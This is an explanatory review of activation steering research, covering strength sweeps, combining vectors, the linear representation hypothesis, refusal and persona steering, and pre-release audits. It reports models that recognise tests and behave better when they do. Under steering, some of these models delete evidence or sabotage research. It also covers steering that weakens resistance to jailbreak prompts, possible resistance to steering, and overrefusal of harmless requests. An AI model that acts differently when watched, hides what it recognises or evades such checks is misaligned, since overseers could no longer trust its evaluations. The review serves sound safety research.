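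Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that difference-of-means vectors behave this way in a simplified language model with no attention or normalisation, where each concept is a separate set of words. In this model, a word's push is its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. At high strength, the most probable word is therefore the one that best distinguishes the positive contexts from the negative ones. This may help explain why Stolfo and colleagues succeeded with required words, since the required word was probably the most distinctive continuation at the point where they took their activations.

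The researchers then steered eleven real models towards twelve concepts. As the strength increased, most of the concept-related tokens they tracked rose in probability and then fell, while a few became the most probable. At a strength of 200, the top tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for mathematics included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". When the researchers steered at the last layer, the top tokens were generally the ones with the largest predicted push. This was not true at middle layers, where most researchers steer, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

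Very strong steering also makes the model's output stop depending on the prompt. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than h, so the normalised sum is almost the same as the normalised v. Later layers can't restore the differences between prompts, because they take normalised activations as input and so add only a limited amount. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits then approach fixed values that depend on the vector and not on the prompt, so a question about France and a question about Japan must eventually get the same answer.

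Smaller strengths also raise the average prediction error on ordinary text. In the simplified model, the increase is proportional to α² when α is small, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples it. No strength lowers the error, because the model is assumed to predict its training data perfectly. In the real models, the error on a million tokens of web text also rose in either direction from zero and levelled off at high strengths.

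### Strength sweeps on broad and exact targets

SteerEval's main results don't show whether stronger steering would have produced the required wording, because the search for a strength usually chose the lowest value. Xu and colleagues also varied the strength systematically in Qwen 2.5 7B, for personality and language features. Stronger steering generally raised the concept score at first. Beyond a certain range, the answers became less fluent and followed the question less well, so the combined score peaked at a moderate strength.

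The pattern was clearest for broad attitudes, and the gains were smaller and less consistent at the two narrower levels. In examples that follow one concept through all three levels, the score for required wording often stayed low even after fluency and instruction following had dropped. A stronger vector can therefore damage the text without producing the required word. The competition between words would explain this, but so would the rarity of SteerEval's required words, and the sweep doesn't separate the two causes.

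Bas and Novak tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on their 50 behaviours. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Personality traits and misaligned behaviour declined earlier than persona archetypes and format cues, and answers in the style of public figures lost quality early.

The steered answers were on average little more than half as relevant as the prompted ones, but that average covers all trials. If it includes the strongest settings, it overstates how much steering reduces relevance at a well-chosen strength.

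A minority of behaviours, mostly formats and styles, benefited from stronger steering. This counts against the idea that more strength helps only with broad properties. A format such as double spacing repeats one small change, so a vector could push that change the most.

### Facts in steered summaries

A summary's tone can vary, but its facts must match the source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used difference-of-means vectors to steer the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries in 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

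Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, news summaries by the smallest Llama model averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt to emphasize the positive. The steering vector brought the average to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Steering had a stronger effect than prompting in small models and about the same effect in large ones.

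To check their automatic measures of quality, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. The ratings below are for steering towards simpler language.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

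At strength 1, the vector made the summaries simpler with little downside. Raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 made them barely any simpler but lowered fluency by 0.24. At strength 2, simplicity was falling too.

The text broke down in two stages. First, the model made up facts to fit the property it was being steered towards. One article reported that the airline Finnair had been criticised for wrongly saying it did not fly over Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the smallest Llama model wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. Sentiment vectors caused more of these inventions than readability vectors, probably because a summary can be made simpler without changing the events, but making it happier requires happier events.

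At higher strengths, the model repeated words associated with the vector, much as the calculation for very strong steering predicts. The worst case was toxicity, where the vector had almost no effect up to a strength of about 2, and then the summaries tended to degenerate into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector could overcome only at strengths that also ruined the text.

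Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. This extends the evidence on steering well beyond models of 9 billion parameters, though only for broad properties. Adding a written instruction reduced the strength needed. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting sentiment by about 0.5 took a strength of 0.5 when the prompt asked for the same tone and about 1.5 when it didn't. Combining the vector with an instruction did not prevent breakdown at high strengths, and in some cases made it worse.

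### Several vectors at once

To make an email formal, brief and critical at once, a user can add the vectors for all three traits, but vectors that point in related directions interfere with one another. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, their sum pushes by 1 + c along each of them. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a similarity of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between vectors for a casual and an empathetic one. At equal lengths, adding the first pair would leave 55 per cent of the intended push along each direction, and adding the second would give 146 per cent. The vectors also differ in length, so a long one can outweigh a short one.

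Perpendicular vectors avoid this problem, but combining them still moves the activation further than using one alone. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 1.4 times as long as either one, and the sum of four is twice as long. Steering for four traits at full strength with such vectors therefore moves the activation as far as steering for one trait at double strength, which may be enough to make the text incoherent.

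In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested combinations of up to four vectors. They made difference-of-means vectors for 36 writing preferences and used them to steer Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When used one at a time, the vectors that worked best in both models included those for bullet points, capitalized words for emphasis and a formal tone. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the hardest traits to steer. The researchers suggest that a trait is easier to steer if models already tend to write that way and if it affects the whole text. Several of the easy traits concern layout, so format rules are not always harder to steer than tone.

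They then compared several ways of applying two vectors at once:

- *Orthogonalised*: remove the part of the second vector that lies along the first, then add the two.
- *Different layers*: add each vector at its own layer.
- *Tuned mean*: multiply each vector by its best individual strength and take the average.
- *Unit-length mean*: rescale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by a shared strength.

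The table shows how many points trait expression fell compared with steering for one trait, and how coherent the text was. Both scales run from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated text with a coherence score below 75 as somewhat incoherent.

| Method | Qwen: loss of expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: loss of expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
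| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method of combining the vectors weakened the traits, and only the unit-length means kept the text coherent. One trait often dominated the other. Removing the overlap between the vectors did not solve the problem, which suggests that the total steering strength matters as well as the direction.

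Subbiah and colleagues used three and four vectors to steer the models as they wrote emails and summaries. The intended traits became weaker with each added vector, and with four, most methods showed no sign of them. Text from the unit-length means became more coherent with more vectors, as we would expect if the push was getting too weak. The method divides a fixed total strength by the number of vectors, so each of four traits gets half the push it would get in a pair. The researchers suggest raising the strength each time a trait is added, which would require another search for every combination.

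Some of the loss may also come from the change of task. The vectors came from general questions, and many were already weaker when used singly on summaries or emails. The decline from one vector to four therefore doesn't measure interference alone.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports more favourable results from combining vectors for the language of the answer, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests. Adding them worked reliably when each had a suitable layer and strength, and combinations worked better when the vectors were closer to perpendicular. The three properties are quite unrelated, whereas the traits in the writing study all concern style. Prompting has a similar weakness. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Fritz (2026) found that models often did worse when a prompt asked for two qualities, such as humour and persuasiveness,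 than when it asked for one. Some of the difficulty may therefore lie in writing a text with both qualities, whether the model is steered or prompted.

### One direction for four tasks

Strengthening a vector and adding vectors together rely on two ideas that Chris Olah of Anthropic described in 2024 as parts of the linear representation hypothesis. The first, *intensity as scaling*, is that the length of a feature's vector represents how strongly the feature is present, so doubling a cheerfulness vector should make the text more cheerful. The second, *composition as addition*, is that the model represents two features together as the sum of their vectors, so adding vectors for cheerfulness and formality should produce text that is both cheerful and formal.

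Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, used gradient descent to train a single vector v together with four strengths. At each strength, the vector steers the model towards one of four tasks and not the other three:

α₁v → task 1, α₂v → task 2, α₃v → task 3, α₄v → task 4

One of the tasks is to write a response with negative sentiment. On this task, changing the vector's strength produces a different behaviour rather than a stronger or weaker version of the same one.

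In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their behaviours, the sum would have produced the first two behaviours together.

Hewitt concludes that networks can process directions in a highly non-linear way, and that researchers should not build their intuitions on the hypothesis. Instead, they should expect a model to respond to any intervention in complex ways, and evaluate the results thoroughly. The counterexamples refute the claim that all directions behave linearly, but they are compatible with the weak version of the hypothesis, in which models represent some features linearly.

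### Whether trained vectors are a fair test

Hewitt anticipates the objection that such vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for any combination of numbers that produces the required outputs. On this view, the vectors it finds may not correspond to any feature of the model, while difference-of-means vectors and sparse autoencoder features do. Counterexamples made from unnatural vectors would then be weak evidence of how the model represents concepts.

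To make the objection more precise, suppose that a model has features for tasks A, B and C that combine exactly by addition, and that it does whichever task gets the largest push.

| Vector | Push towards A | Push towards B | Push towards C | Task performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 5 | −5 | 3 | A |
| v₂ | −5 | 5 | 3 | B |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 6 | C |

The sum produces an unrelated third task even though only the final choice in the example is non-linear. Each vector is a mixture that contains a hidden push towards C. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore say that Hewitt added mixtures of features rather than individual ones. Similarly, in the earlier table of cheerful words, the leading word changes from "happy" to "joyful" as the strength rises, although each word's push per unit of strength stays the same.

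All of Hewitt's results would be harder to explain this way, because the vector in the first experiment has to keep four tasks apart over whole answers to different prompts, not just change the most likely next word. Comparing the changes in the logits at two strengths would help to show whether the processing is linear. If it were, the changes would be proportional to the strengths, apart from the effect of normalisation.

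Hewitt replies that nobody has shown the other vectors to be more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. Trained vectors tend to steer better and with fewer side effects, a claim for which Hewitt cites earlier work and a companion piece, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness in a way that excludes the counterexamples and defend that definition. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

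The reply shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the question. Better steering is not evidence that a vector matches one of the model's features, since a mixture may steer better than any single feature. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested for such a match directly, using 950 concepts and four steering methods in Gemma 2 2B. If a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking it down into sparse autoencoder features should produce the features for that concept. The matching features appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. This supports Hewitt's doubt that other steering vectors are more natural. But the test depends on matching features to concepts correctly, and Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelling experiment suggests that the usual labels are often poor.

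Hewitt trained vectors specifically to change tasks as their strength rose. Those experiments show that ordinary difference-of-means vectors are not guaranteed to behave linearly, but they don't show that ordinary vectors also change tasks. The strength sweeps suggest that difference-of-means vectors for broad properties scale roughly as intended over a limited range. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, sentiment rose steadily with the strength of its vector. Steering for one property generally left the others unchanged until the text began to break down, although steering for toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. At higher strengths, the model usually made things up and repeated itself rather than switching to a new task.

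Even within that range, the effect of a given strength varies from prompt to prompt. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes replacing the single direction with a central axis surrounded by sectors, only some of which respond to steering. If this is right, the same vector could work on one prompt and fail on another because their activations lie in different sectors. Increasing the strength would push an activation further along the axis but would not move it to another sector.

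## What this means for using steering in AI safety

Steering suits broad safety targets better than exact ones because a vector's effect varies from prompt to prompt, and in safety work the worst case can matter more than the average. A vector that makes a model less flattering in nine answers out of ten is useful, but keeping a password secret in nine answers out of ten is not enough, because the tenth reveals it. The table sorts eight possible uses. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation.

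| Safety use | Target | What the evidence supports | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce sycophancy | Broad | Works on average, with the opposite effect on some prompts | Finetuning, system prompt |
| Shift a persona trait | Broad | Changes the text; may not change decisions | Finetuning, system prompt |
| Change how readily a model refuses | Broad | Works, but can weaken resistance to adversarial prompts | Finetuning, a classifier that checks requests |
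| Probe behaviour in an audit | Broad | Useful if random vectors serve as a control | More realistic tests, reading the activations |
| Never reveal a given string | Exact | Can make the string less likely, with no guarantee | Keeping it out of the prompt, output filter |
| Follow a conditional rule | Exact | Needs a switch or a variable strength | Ordinary code, prompting, finetuning |
| Make a correct tool call | Exact | Can help with the format but can't supply the details | Written instructions, software that enforces the format |
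| Remove one fact | Exact | No evidence of removal | Filtering the training data, output filter |

### Persona vectors

Chen and co-workers introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control traits such as sycophancy. In the method, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a researcher supplies a trait's name and a short description, and a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it. The target model answers under both prompts. The researcher averages its activations over the tokens of each answer, then computes a difference-of-means vector between the two sets of answers.

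According to Lambert, a model steered towards evil gives slightly less ethical advice at a strength of 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Feng and co-workers made ten steering vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions that psychologists commonly use. For nine of the vectors, the model's personality score changed almost linearly with steering strength.

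Even so, Lambert reports that finetuning works better than steering for giving a model a character, and is more robust than prompting. A developer who controls the training therefore has little reason to add a persona vector to every answer, but the vector has other uses. A monitor can predict how strongly a trait will show in an answer, before the model writes it, by measuring how far the activation at the last prompt token points along the vector. Developers can use a similar measurement to flag training examples likely to shift the model's personality. They can also add the vector during finetuning and remove it afterwards. If the training data would push the model towards flattery, the vector already supplies that push, so the weights don't have to change as much.

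Lu and co-workers steer only when a model drifts too far from its usual character. They made vectors for more than 275 characters, such as a teacher and a trickster, and found that the characters differ most in how much they resemble the model's default assistant. In long conversations with a distressed user, the activations can move away from the assistant. A correction called activation capping brings them back:

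h′ = h + max(τ − h · v, 0) v

Here v has length 1 and points towards the assistant, and τ is the lowest level the researchers allow. When the level is below τ, the edit adds just enough to reach it. The researchers got the best results with τ at the 25th percentile of the levels they recorded, so the edit leaves most activations unchanged. In one test, a simulated user wanted to stop talking to anyone except the model. The unsteered model welcomed the idea, while the model with capping warned against isolation. Lambert reports that capping reduced harmful answers with little loss of ability.

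### Side effects of steering refusal

Safety training can cause overrefusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because they resemble harmful ones. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied what else changes when steering reduces overrefusal. They tested five methods, including difference-of-means vectors and trained vectors, on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

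Most of the methods made the models answer harmless requests more often. General knowledge, arithmetic and fluency mostly survived, although a trained vector badly damaged one model. The steered models still refused most plainly harmful requests. But adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safety training, got harmful answers from the steered models more often than from the unsteered ones. This happened with every method in every model, even though the researchers had adapted the methods to keep the models refusing harmful requests.

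Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for disguised harmful requests lie close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages a model to answer harmless requests also encourages it to answer disguised harmful ones. The margin by which the model favours refusing may also matter. It is probably wide for plainly harmful requests, so moderate steering doesn't reverse the decision. If the margin is narrow for disguised requests, the same steering can reverse it. The researchers chose the strength of each vector using harmless and plainly harmful requests, which could not have revealed the problem. Anyone who steers a model to refuse less therefore also has to test it on adversarial prompts. A separate classifier that checks requests and answers would add protection that does not depend on the steered model.

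A company can also steer a model to be less helpful. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic announced it would, in a narrow set of cases, modify requests and steer the model without telling users, to avoid helping them develop frontier AI models. After strong criticism, the company changed this within 48 hours, and users now see when a weaker model takes over. A steering vector could plausibly make answers less useful, because many different answers would meet that target. For the same reason, users would have struggled to tell a steered answer from an ordinary poor one.

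### What a model says about itself and what it does

A model that describes itself as more cautious after steering may take just as many risks. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks from psychology, in which the model chooses how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. They added the same vectors at the same strengths in the gambling tasks and the questionnaires.

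Some vectors contrasted descriptions of bold and careful people, and one of these followed the persona vector recipe. Others contrasted instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular task, or the model's own riskier and safer choices. The researchers counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded the effects of random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of vector, model and test met this standard.

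| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Instructions for a task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |

The instructions seem to affect both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from a side feature. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible also pushes the model towards large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such shortcut directions from the vectors, most of them unrelated to risk itself, only 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained, which was indistinguishable from the effects of random vectors. The vectors made from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect, but only 7 per cent carried over to the other gambling task. So even these vectors changed behaviour in one task without making the model bolder in general.

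Self-report and behaviour also depended on largely separate directions. Removing everything the behaviour vectors shared with the self-report vectors left 92 to 97 per cent of the effect on behaviour. Combining one vector of each kind with opposite signs moved self-report and behaviour in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. A steered model can therefore report more caution while taking more risks, so an audit that relied on the questionnaire would fail.

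A change in a model's tone is weak evidence that its conduct has changed. A vector can make cautious words more likely wherever the model describes itself, but the model's choice between two bets depends on how it compares them, and the wording may play no part in that. Similarly, the refusal vector that Gao and colleagues tested changed multiple-choice answers but not written ones. The gap between tone and conduct matters more for honesty or caution in a model that uses tools and makes decisions than for sycophancy in conversation, where the flattering text is itself the conduct.

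The study covers only risk-taking, and it measures single decisions by the probabilities of the possible answers. It doesn't test long tasks in which the model acts on its choices. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that vectors for positive emotions also changed conduct, reducing deliberation and increasing destructive actions. A developer who steered a model to be cheerful might not expect that, so evidence about how steering affects conduct has to come from testing the conduct itself.

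### Steering in a pre-release audit

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model often recognised that it was in a test and said so, which made its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it would act in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how researchers suppressed this recognition with steering. They used sparse autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content, and four vectors made from contrasting prompts. One pair of prompts introduced the same kind of scenario as either fictional or real.

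The main test had 100 scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, it mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time and never took the harmful action. Suppressing any of the vectors made it mention testing less often. Suppressing most of them left the rate of harmful actions at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time without steering.

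As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features. These had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and never led to a harmful action, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase. The control is less convincing for the vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the random features matched the other features in length but did not match those vectors.

Steering raised harmful actions from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but they stayed at zero in a test of financial crime. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved considerably more under steering than the final one did. Anthropic concludes that the model's behaviour improved during training partly because it recognised tests and partly for other reasons.

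Steering suits this kind of audit because the auditors need only a change in how often something happens, but they still have to interpret that change carefully. Anthropic tuned the strengths by hand, left out garbled answers and needed weaker steering for long conversations. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and the researchers note that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. Without steering, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, which suggests that recognising tests accounts for a small part of the ordinary variation in misbehaviour. A harmful action under steering is therefore a reason to investigate further, but the absence of one does not show that the model is safe.

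Such a method is easier to judge on a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints, which label the kind of data a variable holds, during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector made it behave in evaluation as it would in deployment. The vector only had to change whether the model acted as if it was being tested, so it did not have to encode the exact syntax of type hints.

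### Exact safety targets

Suppose a developer wants a model never to reveal a password in its system prompt. Subtracting a vector for the password might make it less likely to appear, as Stolfo and colleagues found with ordinary words, but some risk would remain. If the model reveals the password in one answer out of a thousand, the chance of at least one leak in a thousand independent answers is 63 per cent. The model could also spell the password out or describe it, and a vector for the original tokens might not prevent that. An output filter can block the exact string every time, although it can also miss disguised versions. It is safer to keep the password out of the prompt and let ordinary software check it.

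A fixed steering vector pushes the model the same way in every situation, but a conditional rule, such as discussing a patient's record only with that patient's doctor, requires different behaviour depending on who is asking. Conditional steering applies the vector only when the activations match a condition, but they may not reliably indicate who the user is. Ordinary code can check the user's account and withhold the record before the model runs. Code can't easily check conditions about a message's meaning, such as whether it asks for a diagnosis. For those, developers can use a classifier, a written instruction or finetuning. Conditional steering could also help if a classifier can detect the condition from the activations.

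In a tool call, the model writes text that makes other software act, such as a request to refund a particular order. The text has to name the right function, follow a strict format and include the right order number. Steering can help with formats, but software can guarantee valid syntax by blocking any token that would break the format. Neither method ensures the right order number. The number comes from the conversation, so a fixed vector can't contain it, and steering may make it harder for the model to find, as Luo and colleagues found with facts in a long text.

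Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't remove a fact from the model. At best it keeps the fact out of the output while the vector is in place. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, the forgetting methods whose effect generalised appeared to work like a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour on certain inputs. Filtering the training data keeps the model from learning the fact if the filter catches every source of it and the model can't infer it from what remains. If a model already knows the fact, an output filter can block explicit statements of it.

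### Whether steering will work on stronger models

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the range of useful steering strengths will shrink as models improve. A model can recover from weak steering and return to its original behaviour, while steering that is too strong makes its text incoherent. Better models may recover from stronger steering, until no strength changes their behaviour without ruining their answers. The post cites signs of such recovery in Llama 3.3 70B, and evidence that models can learn to detect steering.

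To test the idea, the author had Claude steer Gemma 3 models of different sizes towards answering "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. The vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in the same sentence. Five simple coding problems were used to measure the damage to the model's abilities. The smaller models could be pushed towards "owl" while they still solved coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The trend was similar in the three smaller models on two more questions, about a city and a planet.

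This was a hard test for steering, because it required one exact answer that contradicted a fact the model knew. The vector was also a poor fit, because it came from the activation at the bird's name, where the model is already predicting what follows. It favoured "owl" over "hawk", although the true answer was "falcon". The other two vectors did contrast the false answer with the true one, and they showed the same trend with model size, which supports the argument. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make facts harder to override without making tone or refusal harder to steer. Readers of the post objected that it tested only the simplest kind of steering, and the author agreed that better methods deserve a more rigorous test.

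Results on other targets don't show the same decline. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries, larger models stayed coherent at strengths that ruined the text of smaller ones. Da Silva and colleagues found task vectors more dependable in large models, and the edit that swaps two concepts worked more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. But none of these studies tested a model that had learned to resist steering. Resistance would be a particular problem in audits, because auditors could mistake a vector's lack of effect for evidence of good behaviour. They can check whether the model still mentions being tested, but it might stop mentioning tests and still recognise them.

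### Steering as a research tool

Steering can be useful in experiments even if it is too unreliable to be a safeguard. Researchers can repeat an experiment, compare the result with those from random vectors and discard a vector that does nothing. If they think a feature causes a behaviour, they can turn the feature down and see whether the behaviour changes.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used steering to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to people who said they intended harm. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly until the researchers added a harmful intention to them, which reduced its accuracy to 48.1 per cent, about the level of guessing. They proposed that features for harm and refusal together lowered the model's attention to the right option. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent, which supports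 this explanation. The result is preliminary, but it shows that steering can restore exact answers when the model can produce them but something else is preventing it.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, cites the audit of Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as one of the cases that led his team towards work on present-day safety problems. Anthropic still analyzes a model's internal state as part of its assessments, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists these analyses under the reliability of the alignment assessment.

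Anthropic's interpretability team now mainly aims to monitor misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Researchers pursuing these aims first need tools that read activations, and can then use steering to test what the readings suggest.

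*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, in which one model is trained to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A description can be plausible but wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Steering can provide such a check. If a description attributes an action to the model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppressing that suspicion should make the action less common.
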